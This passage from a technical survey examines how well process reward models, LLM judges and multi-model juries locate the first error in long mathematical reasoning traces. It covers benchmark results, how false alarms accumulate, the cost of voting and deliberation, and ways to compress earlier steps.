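PRMs did poorly at classifying sections, with a best macro-F1 of 29.2, but they were more useful for ranking them. In about 49% of traces, the section that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored lowest was a labelled error. On average, its five lowest-scoring sections contained 83% of the errors that a list of five could hold. A PRM like this may be a reasonable way to choose which sections a person reads first, even if its classifications are unreliable.

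Newer general models have improved only slightly on these results. Wang and colleagues obtained a macro-F1 of 47.2 with GPT-5.4 and 43.4 with Claude Opus 4.6. They left out ten of the longest traces because Opus returned empty responses to them after several retries.

The scoring rules explain part of the low scores. DeltaBench's published scoring program counts a section as positive if annotators marked it as wrong or as *not useful*, so a judge that looks only for errors will miss positive sections that contain no error. The program also discards anything the judge flags after the last annotated section. Pooled over all traces, this rule raises the ordinary F1 of GPT-5.4's verdicts from 26.9 to 46.2. The score also depends on the metric, since the same verdicts have a balanced F1 of 61.8.

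### Olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* (2025), from Salesforce AI Research, tests judges on harder mathematics. It uses 80 problems from ten recent olympiads, for which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote exam-style proofs in steps. After filtering, 200 solutions remained, with 1,860 steps. Annotators, most with advanced graduate training, spent more than 500 hours labelling every step and marked 780 as wrong. The solutions average about 2,000 tokens and nine steps. They are finished answers, without the exploration and backtracking that preceded them.

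The benchmark has three tasks, and comparing them shows how much harder it is to locate an error than to detect one. All the figures are balanced F1:

| Judge | Every step | Is the whole solution correct? | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |

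GPT-5 scores 20 points lower on naming the first error than on judging the whole solution, and Gemini scores 33 points lower. Part of the gap comes from how the question is asked. When the Salesforce team took the first error from Gemini's step-by-step verdicts instead of asking for it directly, Gemini's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8. Another part probably comes from judges noticing an error only when its consequences appear, which Wang and colleagues describe in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. The analysis in *GPRM* is consistent with this. Without access to later steps, a judge named the wrong step in 37.6% of cases and missed the error altogether in only 13.2%.

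Weak judges fail on Hard2Verify by accepting nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B has a balanced accuracy of 49.4% on the first-error task but a balanced F1 of 2.5. These figures imply that it passed about 98% of the error-free solutions and found the first error in only about 1% of the flawed ones.

The Salesforce team also compared how well three models solved problems with how well they judged their own solutions. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, which the team takes as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But a judge that accepts every step is right about only the correct steps, so its verification rate always equals the solving rate. The result therefore shows only that the models judged better than they would have by accepting every step.

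In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested newer models on the same solutions, scoring every step:

| Judge | Balanced F1 | Error recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 82.8 | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 62.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 | 59.4 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 | 56.5 | 80.8 |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 69.4 | 55.5 | 84.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B (open weights) | 65.4 | 50.3 | 85.0 |

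The judges have similar precision, and roughly four in five of the steps they flag do contain errors. They differ mainly in how many wrong steps they miss, which is more than a third for Opus 4.6 and about a sixth for GPT-5.4. With only 200 solutions, the margin of error is about 3 points for GPT-5.4 and 4 for Opus.

The two tables come from different prompts, so comparing them doesn't reliably show progress over time. With the original prompt, the judge gives a verdict on every step. Wang and colleagues instead ask for a list of defects, each with a quotation as evidence, and tell the judge to leave out any criticism that is not specific enough. The change barely affects GPT-5.4, which scores 85.3 with the original prompt. But gpt-oss-120B scored 74.6 with the original, 9 points more than with the new one. The change may also explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro appears to do worse than its predecessor,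 which scored 83.1. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 are half a point apart, so there is no visible improvement between those versions. Stronger models released since then may do better.

### Why the scores differ so much

The best scores from the three benchmarks look inconsistent side by side:

| Benchmark | Mean length in tokens | What earns credit | Earlier score | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
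| ProcessBench | 264 to 759, by subset | The first error, or "none" | 87.9 (o1-mini) | 90.6 (Opus 5.5, easier half, with reference solutions) |
| Hard2Verify | 2,008 | Every step | 85.8 (GPT-5) | 83.9 (GPT-5.4) |
| DeltaBench | 4,418 | Every faulty section | 40.8 (GPT-4-turbo) | 47.2 (GPT-5.4) |

Using one measure removes some of the inconsistency between scores. With the same prompt and balanced F1, GPT-5.4 scores 83.9 on Hard2Verify and 61.8 on DeltaBench. The remaining 22-point gap must come from differences in the traces and their labels.

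A judge's score depends partly on where the errors come from. In PRMBench, another benchmark with a label for every step, a language model inserted the errors into correct solutions. On PRMBench, Zhang and colleagues report 66.8 for GPT-4o and 68.8 for o1-mini, a difference of 2 points. On ProcessBench, where models made the errors while solving problems, the same two judges are 26 points apart. The order of two judges can also reverse, as when the 14-billion-parameter GPRM beats o1-mini by almost 6 points on PRMBench but trails it by 12 on ProcessBench. GPRM's first stage of training used inserted errors, which may have helped it on PRMBench. A high score on inserted errors is therefore weak evidence that a judge will do well on real traces.

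How well a judge does also depends on the ability of the model that wrote the solution. In Hard2Verify, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged their own and one another's proofs, and all three found Claude's mistakes the easiest to catch. Claude was the weakest solver, with four fully correct solutions out of 72. Both GPT-5 and Gemini caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's proofs. Benchmarks built from older models' solutions may therefore overstate how well a judge would do on solutions from newer models.

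Proofs are also harder to judge than calculations. When a problem has a numerical answer, a capable judge can solve it independently and look for the step where the trace departs from its own solution. It may also have memorised the answer, since the problems in ProcessBench had been public for years. In a proof, the fault is often something missing. In one example from Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general identity but established it at only one point. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. The judge Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps. About 10% of the problems in ProcessBench are open-ended, compared with 78.5% in Hard2Verify. Harder, open-ended problems can lower scores substantially. On the same task of naming the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

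Hard2Verify counts any step based on an error as wrong, so judges tend to score higher when every step is scored than when only the first error is. Suppose the first error in a ten-step proof is at step 4 and every later step depends on it. A judge that notices the problem one step late and marks steps 5 to 10 has found six of the seven wrong steps with no false alarms. Its balanced F1 on that proof is 92%, but its exact localisation score is zero. This probably explains much of the difference between GPT-5's 85.8 on every step and its 69.7 on the first error. The first-error score is the relevant one for a system that rewrites a trace from the first error onwards.

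The effect of length is the least certain. In DeltaBench, He and colleagues found that prompted judges did markedly worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on those of 1,000 to 3,000. PRMs, which score one section after another, were steadier but weaker overall. But harder problems produce longer traces, so the decline could come from the difficulty of the mathematics. None of these benchmarks varies length while holding difficulty fixed. A test could do this by adding different amounts of correct but unnecessary working to a solution with a known error, then checking whether the judge still finds the error.

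The physics study gives some reason to doubt that length is the main obstacle. Its traces were short, but the questions were at the limit of what frontier models could solve. Working answer-blind, the eight judges averaged only 63.7% balanced accuracy, though some fairly weak models lowered the average. Still, these judges had more trouble with ten steps of difficult physics than GPT-5.4 had with two thousand tokens of olympiad mathematics.

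## Judging the steps: one at a time, all at once, or by several judges

A judge can read a whole trace and answer once, or it can give a separate verdict on every step. Separate verdicts make the judge consider each step, but each verdict adds another chance of a false alarm. Developers can also have several judges read the same trace. This catches more errors, but the judges often disagree, so developers need a rule for combining their findings.

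### Three procedures

In the simplest procedure, the judge reads the whole trace in a single call and answers with a step number or "none". In the physics study, Yeadon and colleagues also asked the judge for a confidence from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. An answer like this doesn't show which steps the judge checked.

The second procedure, which Yeadon and colleagues tested under the name STEP, makes one call per step. Call $k$ contains only the problem and steps 1 to $k$. The judge is prompted to assume that the earlier steps have already passed a check and to decide whether step $k$ introduces an error. A program then takes the earliest flagged step as the location of the error. This procedure can run while the solver is still writing, so it suits a judge that has to stop an agent before it acts.

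PRMs that output numbers also judge each step from the text up to that point, but they score the whole trace in one pass through the network. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports about 0.0005 seconds per trace for such a PRM and about 0.03 seconds, roughly 60 times as long, for one that writes out its reasoning.

The third procedure makes one call per step with the later steps visible. GPRM, the model by Zhang and colleagues, works this way. Its input for step $i$ is

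$$X_i = (Q, H_i, s_i, F_i),$$

where $Q$ is the problem, $H_i$ contains the earlier steps with the verdict on each, $s_i$ is the current step and $F_i$ contains the remaining steps. The model writes an analysis in four parts. It checks whether the step agrees with the earlier ones, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it still serves the problem, and whether its own logic and arithmetic are right. The analysis ends with the word "correct" or "incorrect". A program adds this verdict to the history before the model judges step $i+1$, which is why Zhang and colleagues call the process recursive.

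The second check can expose an error that looks harmless where it occurs. In the notebook trace with the added seventh step, for example, GPRM would have access to the contradictory figure of 36 when it judged step 3, while a judge without access to the later steps would have to detect the mistake from step 3 alone.

Judging one step at a time costs more because the judge reads the same text again and again. A single call on a trace of $n$ steps and $T$ tokens reads $T$ tokens. If all steps are equally long, $n$ calls with later steps hidden read $T(n+1)/2$ tokens, and $n$ calls on the full trace read $Tn$. The AIME solutions that Wang and colleagues collected for *Reasoning Jury* came from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and averaged 154 steps and 13,025 tokens. For a trace of that size, the three procedures compare as follows:

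| Procedure | Input to each call | Output of each call | Calls | Trace tokens read | Reading cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | Problem, all steps | First error, or "none" | 1 | 13,000 | $0.07 |
| Stepwise, later steps hidden | Problem, steps 1 to $k$ | Verdict on step $k$ | 154 | 1.0 million | $5 |
| Stepwise, later steps visible | Problem, all steps, earlier verdicts | Analysis and verdict on step $k$ | 154 | 2.0 million | $10 |

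The costs are based on Claude Opus 4.6's list price of $5 per million input tokens and exclude the instructions and the judge's output. Many providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which would narrow the gap. A small specialised model is also much cheaper to run than Opus. Zhang and colleagues measured about 19,300 tokens per problem for a GPRM with 4 billion parameters. Hiding the later steps reduced this by only 9%, probably because the solutions were short and the model's analyses used most of the tokens.

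### How false alarms add up

Suppose a judge wrongly flags a correct step with probability $f$, and its verdicts on different steps are independent. All $n$ steps of a sound trace then pass with probability

$$(1-f)^n.$$

A judge with $f = 0.02$ is right about 98% of correct steps, which sounds good. But $0.98^{60}$ is about 0.30, so the judge flags about 70% of sound traces with 60 steps. The share rises quickly with length:

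| Steps in a sound trace | Flagged if $f$ = 2% | Flagged if $f$ = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 60 | 70% | 11% |
| 154 | 96% | 27% |
| 456 | more than 99.9% | 60% |

To pass 90% of sound 60-step traces, the judge could wrongly flag only about one correct step in 570.

False alarms also spoil localisation in flawed traces, because the program reports the earliest flagged step. If the first error is at step $k$ and the judge flags a wrong step with probability $s$, its *sensitivity*, then the chance of naming the error exactly is

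$$s\,(1-f)^{k-1}.$$

With $s = 0.9$, $f = 0.02$ and an error at step 40, this is $0.9 \times 0.98^{39}$, or about 41%. In 55% of cases, the judge flags one of the 39 correct steps first. In fewer than 5% of cases, it reaches step 40 and wrongly accepts it. This judge would detect at least 95% of such traces as flawed but correctly locate the error in fewer than half of them.

Real verdicts are not independent, since a judge that misreads the problem may wrongly flag many steps of the same trace. False alarms that cluster this way affect fewer traces. In the extreme case where the judge flags either every step of a sound trace or none, a 2% rate per step means it flags only 2% of sound traces. The calculation therefore shows how badly false alarms can accumulate when they are scattered, and a developer would have to measure how much they cluster.

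In *Rethinking Reward Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues prove a similar theorem. They compare PRMs, which combine a score for each step, with outcome reward models, which read the whole trace and give one score. The expected squared error of a PRM's score, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while that of an outcome reward model stays below a constant.

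A simple case shows why. If a trace's score is the product of its step scores, its logarithm is the sum of theirs, so the errors add up. The sum of $n$ independent errors, each with variance $\sigma^2$, has variance $n\sigma^2$. The theorem allows some correlation between the errors on different steps, but limits its strength. The constant bound for outcome reward models also assumes that the variance of their error is limited. That assumption may fail if long traces are harder to judge in one reading, as He and colleagues' results on DeltaBench suggest.

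Lee, Lee and colleagues also tested the effect on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. They sorted the traces into eight groups by length; the shortest traces had one or two steps and the longest group had 14 to 162. The PRMs lost considerably more accuracy on longer traces than the outcome reward models did. The researchers then used each model to choose the best of several answers, and correlated its gain over a simple majority vote with the average trace length in each subject. The correlation was −0.61 for the PRM that writes out its reasoning, so it tended to help less in subjects with longer traces. For the PRM that outputs numbers, the correlation was −0.06, or practically none.

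These results are weaker evidence about localisation than they may seem, for two reasons. The PRM that writes out its reasoning had little training on long traces, because the filter that selected its training data removed many of them. The models also had to predict whether the final answer was right, not where the error was. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of the solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, and the PRMs did especially badly on these. A PRM that flags the wrong step in such a solution fails this test, although it would pass a test of localisation.

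In the STEP results from Yeadon and colleagues, the eight judges named the first wrong step in an average of 19.6% of the flawed physics traces when they judged step by step, compared with 26.1% when they read the whole trace at once. Balanced accuracy fell from 63.7% to 61.4%.

Accumulated false alarms don't seem to explain the decline. The judges missed 42.2% of the errors when judging step by step and 38.3% in a single call. Together with the balanced accuracies, these figures imply that the judges passed about 65% of sound traces under both procedures. The most and least cautious judges both passed more sound traces when judging step by step. Claude Fable 5 passed 96.7%, compared with 96.1% in a single call, and DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 17.8%, compared with 7.8%.

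But these traces had only about ten steps, so false alarms had few chances to accumulate. Assuming exactly ten steps per trace and independent verdicts, we estimate that Fable 5 wrongly flagged about 0.3% of correct steps and would flag 18% of sound traces with 60 steps. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly flagged about 16% of correct steps and would flag almost every sound 60-step trace.

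Yeadon and colleagues suspect that judges use the end of a trace as a clue, and STEP hides the end until the last call. They also warn that STEP changes several things at once, since it hides later text, divides the trace and requires a decision on every step. The result shows that checking a trace as it is being written can be harder than reviewing it afterwards, but it does not show why.

### What the later steps add

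GPRM makes it possible to test the value of later steps separately. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the input from a 4-billion-parameter version and measured its average F1 on ProcessBench:

| | Later steps hidden | Later steps visible |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts not shown | 57.0 | 61.1 |
| Earlier verdicts shown | 56.3 | 72.3 |

Earlier verdicts and later steps help the judge mainly in combination. Showing the earlier verdicts made no real difference while the later steps were hidden, but added 11 points once they were visible. On PRMBench, which scores every step, hiding the later steps lowered the score by only 1.3 points. Later steps therefore seem to help mostly with deciding where an error began. In a separate analysis, showing them reduced the share of cases in which the judge named the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%.

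The 16-point loss from hiding later steps probably overstates their value. Zhang and colleagues trained GPRM on the full input, so removing part of it may lower accuracy more than training without that part would have. GenPRM, an earlier model with 7 billion parameters, judges each step without access to later ones and still averages 74.3 on ProcessBench. The finished 4-billion-parameter GPRM also averages 74.3, and the 14-billion-parameter version scores only 1.5 points more. Later steps may help a smaller model match a larger one, but they have not produced a large gain in accuracy.

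Seeing later steps could also lead a judge to forgive errors. Zhang and colleagues want GPRM to accept a step that looks wrong in isolation if later reasoning uses and confirms it. This is sensible for an exploratory step, but under the physics study's rules, a false claim still counts as the first error even if the solver corrects it later.

The training data may add to this tendency. The human-labelled traces in PRM800K stop at the first error, so Zhang and colleagues had another model write the missing steps and kept only continuations that reached a wrong answer. GPRM could have learned to associate wrong steps with wrong final answers, which would make it more likely to miss errors in traces that reach the correct answer.

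### Flagging too late and too early

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two mistakes a judge can make when locating the first error in a trace. Suppose the first error is at step $y$ and the judge answers $\hat{y}$. If $\hat{y} > y$, the judge flagged the trace too late, which is a *soundness mistake*. If $\hat{y} < y$, it flagged the trace too early, which is a *completeness mistake*. The answer "none" counts as infinity, so accepting a flawed trace is the extreme case of flagging too late, and any flag on a sound trace is too early.

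The judge in the calculation above almost always errs by flagging too early, but the physics judges, when they read whole traces, erred mostly by flagging too late or not at all. They flagged 14.7% of the flawed traces too early and 20.9% too late, and missed the error in another 38.3%. A sensitivity of 0.9 is therefore optimistic for difficult material, and reducing only false alarms would leave most of these judges' mistakes uncorrected.

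Whether it is worse for a judge to reject a correct step or accept a wrong one depends on what happens after the verdict. Balcan and colleagues consider a judge that checks each step before the solver continues. If the judge rejects a correct step, the solver can try again, but if it accepts a wrong one, the solver builds on the error. Similarly, when the solver repairs a finished trace, it redoes some correct steps if the judge places the error too early, but keeps the error if the judge places it too late. When people have to review every flagged trace, however, frequent false alarms may be worse than an occasional missed error.

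Balcan and colleagues also show that guaranteeing no late flags can greatly increase the total number of mistakes. Suppose that one of 1,000 candidate rules for checking steps is correct, and a learner sees the true location of the error after each trace. If the learner follows the majority of the rules that are still possible, every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes no more than ten mistakes. A learner that must never flag too late has to flag a step whenever any remaining rule does. In the worst case, it makes 999 mistakes, all of them too early. For that same set of rules, allowing a single late mistake reduces the total to one. The theory assumes that one of the candidate rules is perfect, which no one can assume of language models, but it suggests that tolerating a few missed errors can prevent many false alarms.

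### Voting

Repeating a judgement and taking a vote can remove random mistakes. If three independent judges each flag a correct step with probability $f$, at least two flag it with probability $3f^2 - 2f^3$, which is 0.12% for $f = 0.02$. A majority vote would flag 7% of sound 60-step traces instead of 70%, and locate the error at step 40 in 93% of cases instead of 41%.

By the same formula, a majority vote does worse than a single judge when each judge usually misses an error. If each of the three has a 40% chance of catching it, a majority catches it only 35% of the time.

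Voting worked well in *ScalePRM* (2025), by Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, who used it to label training data. They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judge every step of each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict for each step. The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. The majority verdicts matched theirs on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. A PRM trained on the majority labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks and 66.4 for one trained on labels from a model that knew the correct answers.

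Still, 89% is well short of what independent checks would achieve. If each check had a 76% chance of being right on every step, a majority vote of 16 would be right more than 98% of the time. Some of the remaining disagreements may be mistakes by the human annotators. But the gap also suggests that the model gets some steps wrong in most of its attempts, so the majority vote is wrong too.

### A jury of judges

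*Reasoning Jury* replaces the simple vote with a two-phase procedure. In the first phase, several judges, or jurors, independently read the problem, the numbered trace and the final solution. Each returns a list of specific defects, which must include any step that rests on an earlier error.

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of the second phase. In *consolidation*, one model reads the trace together with all the lists. It checks the jurors' findings against the trace, merges duplicates and adds any defects the jurors missed. The model is instructed not to treat the number of jurors who reported a defect as evidence for it.

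In *deliberation*, the jurors discuss their findings under a moderator, which is another language model. The moderator chooses which juror speaks next and asks it to defend, clarify or withdraw a particular claim. The juror rereads the trace and replies. The discussion ends when the jurors all agree, start repeating themselves, or go a full round without a new argument. The moderator then writes the final list.

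Wang and colleagues hide the problem and the trace from the moderator so that it does not form its own opinion and favour the jurors who share it. They did not test whether this makes a difference. The rule for the final list probably matters more. A defect stays on the list if a majority of jurors supports it, or if one juror raised it and nobody objected. An error that only one juror noticed can therefore stay on the list, whereas a majority vote would discard it.

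The table below gives balanced F1 over all steps on Hard2Verify, the benchmark of olympiad proofs. It also includes two simpler ways of combining the first-phase lists. A majority vote keeps the steps that more than half of the jurors flagged, and a union keeps every step that at least one juror flagged. The ± values are 95% confidence intervals, shown where Wang and colleagues report them.

| Jury | Best member alone | Majority vote | Union | Consolidation | Deliberation |
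|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2 | 83.9 ± 2.8 | 75.0 | 81.5 | 83.2 ± 2.7 | 84.4 ± 2.5 |
| The same jury without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 ± 3.7 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 81.3 ± 2.7 | 81.7 ± 2.6 |
| Five large open-weight models | 69.4 ± 4.4 | 59.3 | 79.3 | 78.8 ± 3.1 | 80.2 ± 3.1 |
| Five small and medium open-weight models | 65.4 ± 4.5 | 54.9 | 79.4 | 79.3 ± 3.2 | 80.8 ± 3.0 |
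| Three runs of gpt-oss-120B | 69.3 | 67.4 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 82.3 |

A jury helps when no member is much better than the others. The three mixed-model juries that exclude GPT-5.4 beat their best members by 8 to 15 points, well outside the margins of error. With GPT-5.4 on the jury, the gain is only half a point. GPT-5.4 alone also scores higher than the jury of three gpt-oss runs, 83.9 against 82.3. The gpt-oss jury does beat Opus, Sonnet and Gemini, as Wang and colleagues emphasise, but no jury in their results clearly outperforms GPT-5.4, the best single judge.

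The first-phase prompt may also exaggerate the gain for weaker models. A single gpt-oss-120B scored 74.6 with the benchmark's original prompt, and measured from that score, the jury of three adds about 8 points rather than 13.

Majority voting does badly because the jurors' lists of wrong steps are short and seldom overlap. One gpt-oss juror finds about 54% of the wrong steps, a majority of three finds 52%, and the union of their lists finds 74%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from pooling the lists, which requires no discussion. Deliberation scores one to three points higher than the union for most juries, but the union is slightly ahead for the frontier jury without GPT-5.4. The union may be good enough for a developer who needs only step numbers. Deliberation also removes duplicates and deals with contradictory claims, although Wang and colleagues did not check whether the resulting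 explanations were accurate.

The jury's composition mattered less than its members' ability. Three runs of gpt-oss-120B did as well as five different models of similar or smaller size, but three runs of the weaker Qwen3.6-27B reached only 72.5. The small and medium jury scored 80.8 with five members, 76.8 with three and 73.5 with two. The choice of moderator changed the open-weight juries' scores by 3 to 4 points in deliberation and by about 6 in consolidation, where one model makes the final decision alone.

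### Blind spots that judges share

The union figures also show how often jurors miss the same errors. The three gpt-oss jurors miss about 48%, 47% and 45% of the wrong steps. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same step about 10% of the time:

$$0.477 \times 0.465 \times 0.447 \approx 0.10.$$

In fact, the union misses 26%. Using different models hardly helps. If the five small and medium models missed wrong steps independently, 7% would go undetected by all of them, but the union misses 22%. For the five large models, the figures are 6% and 25%.

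Some of this overlap arises because Hard2Verify counts every step that rests on an earlier error as an error too. A juror that misses one early mistake may therefore miss a whole run of steps, and several jurors can easily do so in the same proof. Some errors are also harder to detect than others. Either way, extra jurors help with errors that each of them detects some of the time, but not with errors that all of them consistently accept. A missing case in a proof could be such an error if every juror judges the argument complete without it.

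Judges can also be misled in the same direction. When Yeadon and colleagues gave seven judges a false reference answer, all seven shifted their verdicts towards it. If judges share such a bias, a vote among them makes a wrong verdict look better supported.

### Pooled lists also pool false alarms

Combining lists catches more wrong steps but also flags more correct ones. The scores on Hard2Verify imply that a single gpt-oss juror wrongly flags about 7% of correct steps, while the jury flags about 14% after deliberation. Balanced F1 still rises, because the jury finds 79% of the wrong steps, compared with 54% for a single juror.

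The trade-off may be less favourable for finding the first error. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the jury does this, but the formula for stepwise judging gives a rough estimate. If the earliest flagged step counts as the answer, one juror has about a 44% chance of locating an error at step 4 exactly, and the jury has a 51% chance. For an error at step 10, the chances are 29% and 21%. The jury would lose its advantage after about step 6, although this crossing point is unreliable because the calculation assumes independent verdicts and the same sensitivity for first errors as for later ones. The estimate does show that a higher score over all steps does not guarantee better localisation in a long trace.

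Results on the longer traces of DeltaBench show the same trade-off on a larger scale. The jury of three gpt-oss runs had a balanced F1 of 61.5, while its members scored between 53.3 and 55.7 individually. The plain union scored 61.7, GPT-5.4 scored 61.8 and Opus 4.6 scored 58.4. Wang and colleagues report no confidence intervals here, and differences of a few tenths of a point are unlikely to be meaningful.

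The jury found 64% of the sections that the annotators had marked positive, compared with about 42% for a single juror. But it also flagged 40% of the acceptable sections, up from about 22%. Only 17% of the sections it flagged were positive. That figure may be low partly because the prompt tells jurors to flag everything that depends on an earlier error, which the annotators may not have done. Even so, anyone using the jury's list to check a long trace would read many sections that the annotators had accepted.

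### What a jury costs

Wang and colleagues compared the cost of judging the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify:

| | Opus 4.6, one call each | Three gpt-oss jurors, consolidation | Three gpt-oss jurors, deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 200 | 800 | 2,173 |
| Tokens read and written | 4.2 million | 14.3 million | 31.9 million |
| Total cost | $79.13 | $6.50 | $12.35 |
| Balanced F1 | 73.7 | 80.3 | 82.3 |

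With deliberation, the jury uses almost eight times as many tokens as Opus but costs less than a sixth as much, because its price per token is lower. At July 2026 list prices, a million output tokens cost $25 from Opus and $0.62 from gpt-oss-120B. Wang and colleagues give no cost for GPT-5.4, the only single judge that outscored the jury, so it is unclear which of the two is cheaper.

Deliberation is also slow, because jurors respond in turn and the number of turns isn't known in advance. The delay matters little when cleaning a training set overnight, but it would be a serious obstacle in reinforcement learning, where the solver waits for a verdict before its next update, or when a judge has to approve an agent's next action. Consolidation runs the jurors in parallel and then adds only one call.

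### Using the jury's diagnoses

A jury's written findings can be useful even where it locates errors no more accurately than a single judge. In the retry experiment on AIME problems, a jury of four large open-weight models examined 64 solutions to each of 30 problems. The solver, Nemotron 3 Super, then received its old trace with the jury's diagnoses and severity ratings and was told to solve the problem again from scratch. These findings raised its accuracy from 71.2% to 76.2%.

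The jury flagged 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers. It also flagged 505 of the 1,536 with correct answers, about a third. Without human labels, there is no way to tell how many of these were false alarms and how many contained real but harmless errors. In either case, the retry put correct answers at risk:

| What the solver received | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
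|---|---|---|
| Locations only | 146 of 372 | 27 of 505 |
| Locations, diagnoses and severity | 181 of 372 | 18 of 505 |

The diagnoses thus helped in both directions. Because solutions to the same problem resemble one another, Wang and colleagues also compared the two conditions problem by problem. The average advantage was 4.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6.1). Some diagnoses stated the correct value, so part of the advantage may have come from receiving a correction rather than an explanation.

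The experiment gives much weaker evidence about the value of the locations themselves. Before the retry, 57.6% of the flagged solutions had correct answers, and after a retry with only the locations as feedback, 71.2% did. But the jury had flagged these solutions largely because something had gone wrong in them, so a fresh attempt with no feedback would probably have done better too. Wang and colleagues did not test this, so the 13.6-point rise combines the effect of knowing where the defects were with the effect of trying again.

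## Compressing the earlier steps

A judge that checks a long trace one step at a time needs only a small part of what came before, such as the 34 euros from step 4 when it checks step 5 of the notebook trace. Keeping only such facts in the judge's memory saves money and keeps irrelevant text out of the prompt. But the model or program that writes this memory may drop or correct the step that contains the error.

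### What a memory has to hold

A bare list of results would not be enough. Suppose a model is proving that $n^3 - n$ is divisible by 3 for every whole number $n$. It tries induction, gives up, factorises the expression and then goes through the three possible remainders when $n$ is divided by 3. When it reaches the last of them, a good memory might contain the following:

| Kind of entry | Content | Source |
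|---|---|---|
| Established result | $n^3 - n = (n-1)\,n\,(n+1)$ | Step 5 |
| Definition | $k$ is a whole number | Step 6 |
| Result that holds only for $n = 3k+1$ | $n - 1$ is divisible by 3 | Step 8 |
| Live assumption | $n = 3k + 2$ | Step 9 |
| Cases | $3k$ and $3k+1$ finished, $3k+2$ open | Steps 7 to 9 |
| Abandoned branch | Induction on $n$ | Steps 1 to 4 |

Without the live assumption, a judge would see no grounds for the solver's next claim, that $n + 1$ is divisible by 3, and might flag a correct step. The judge needs the list of cases to notice when a proof ends with one missing, as happened in one of Claude Sonnet 4's proofs in Hard2Verify. The entry for the abandoned branch matters if the solver later relies on something it derived during the failed induction.

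### What it saves

For example, a trace of 150 steps with 400 tokens each has 60,000 tokens. A judge that rereads all the steps so far before each verdict reads about half the trace per call on average, for a total of $60{,}000 \times 151/2$, or about 4.5 million tokens.

With a memory of 1,500 tokens, each call contains only the memory and the current step:

$$150 \times (1{,}500 + 400) = 285{,}000.$$

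That is a sixteenth as much reading, but the judge also has to write the memory. If it rewrites all 1,500 tokens after every step, it produces 225,000 tokens in total. At Claude Opus 4.6's list prices, an output token costs five times as much as an input token, so the writing costs about four times as much as the reading. It is much cheaper to append a new entry of, say, 40 tokens after each step. The memory then grows to 6,000 tokens, but the judge writes each entry only once.

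*Prompt caching*, the discount for recently processed text, changes the comparison again. It covers only the opening part that a prompt shares with a recent one. A growing trace suits this well, because each prompt repeats the previous one and adds a step. A memory that changes from beginning to end after every step gains almost nothing. The last column below assumes that cached text costs a tenth of the normal price:

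| What the judge reads before each verdict | Tokens read | Memory tokens written | Cost | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier steps | 4.53 million | 0 | $22.65 | $2.54 |
| A 1,500-token memory, rewritten each time | 285,000 | 225,000 | $7.05 | $7.05 |
| A memory that grows by 40 tokens per step | 507,000 | 6,000 | $2.69 | $0.70 |

These figures exclude the instructions, the problem and the verdicts, and apply when the same call judges the step and updates the memory. A smaller model could write the memory for less. Even so, with caching, rereading the full trace can be cheaper than maintaining a memory that the judge keeps rewriting, in which case cost alone is a weak reason to compress.

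Accuracy is a better reason than cost to compress the earlier steps. Caching lowers the price of the earlier text but leaves all of it in the context window, so it does not reduce context rot. Some material, such as the screenshots an agent collects while operating a computer, does not fit in the window at all.

Few experiments compare the same judge with full and compressed context, so it is hard to say whether compression makes judges more accurate. None of the work below makes this comparison on long reasoning traces with labelled first errors.

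### Summarise the trace, then judge the summary

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, have one language model rewrite a long trace as a short solution, and a second model judge only the rewritten version. The first model leaves out failed attempts, repeated calculations and assumptions that the solver later rejected. From the problem $P$ and the summary's steps $S = (s_0, \dots, s_{n-1})$, the judge $\pi$ produces an explanation $\hat{E}$ and the index $\hat{\ell}$ of the first wrong step:

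$$(\hat{E}, \hat{\ell}) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid P, S), \qquad \hat{\ell} \in \{-1, 0, \dots, n-1\},$$

where −1 means that there is no error.

Wu and colleagues first tried to use the short solution that reasoning models usually write after the trace. It left out crucial intermediate steps, and changing the prompt did not help. They therefore had DeepSeek-V3 summarise the trace itself and keep all calculations, enumerations and case analyses. The summaries average about seven steps.

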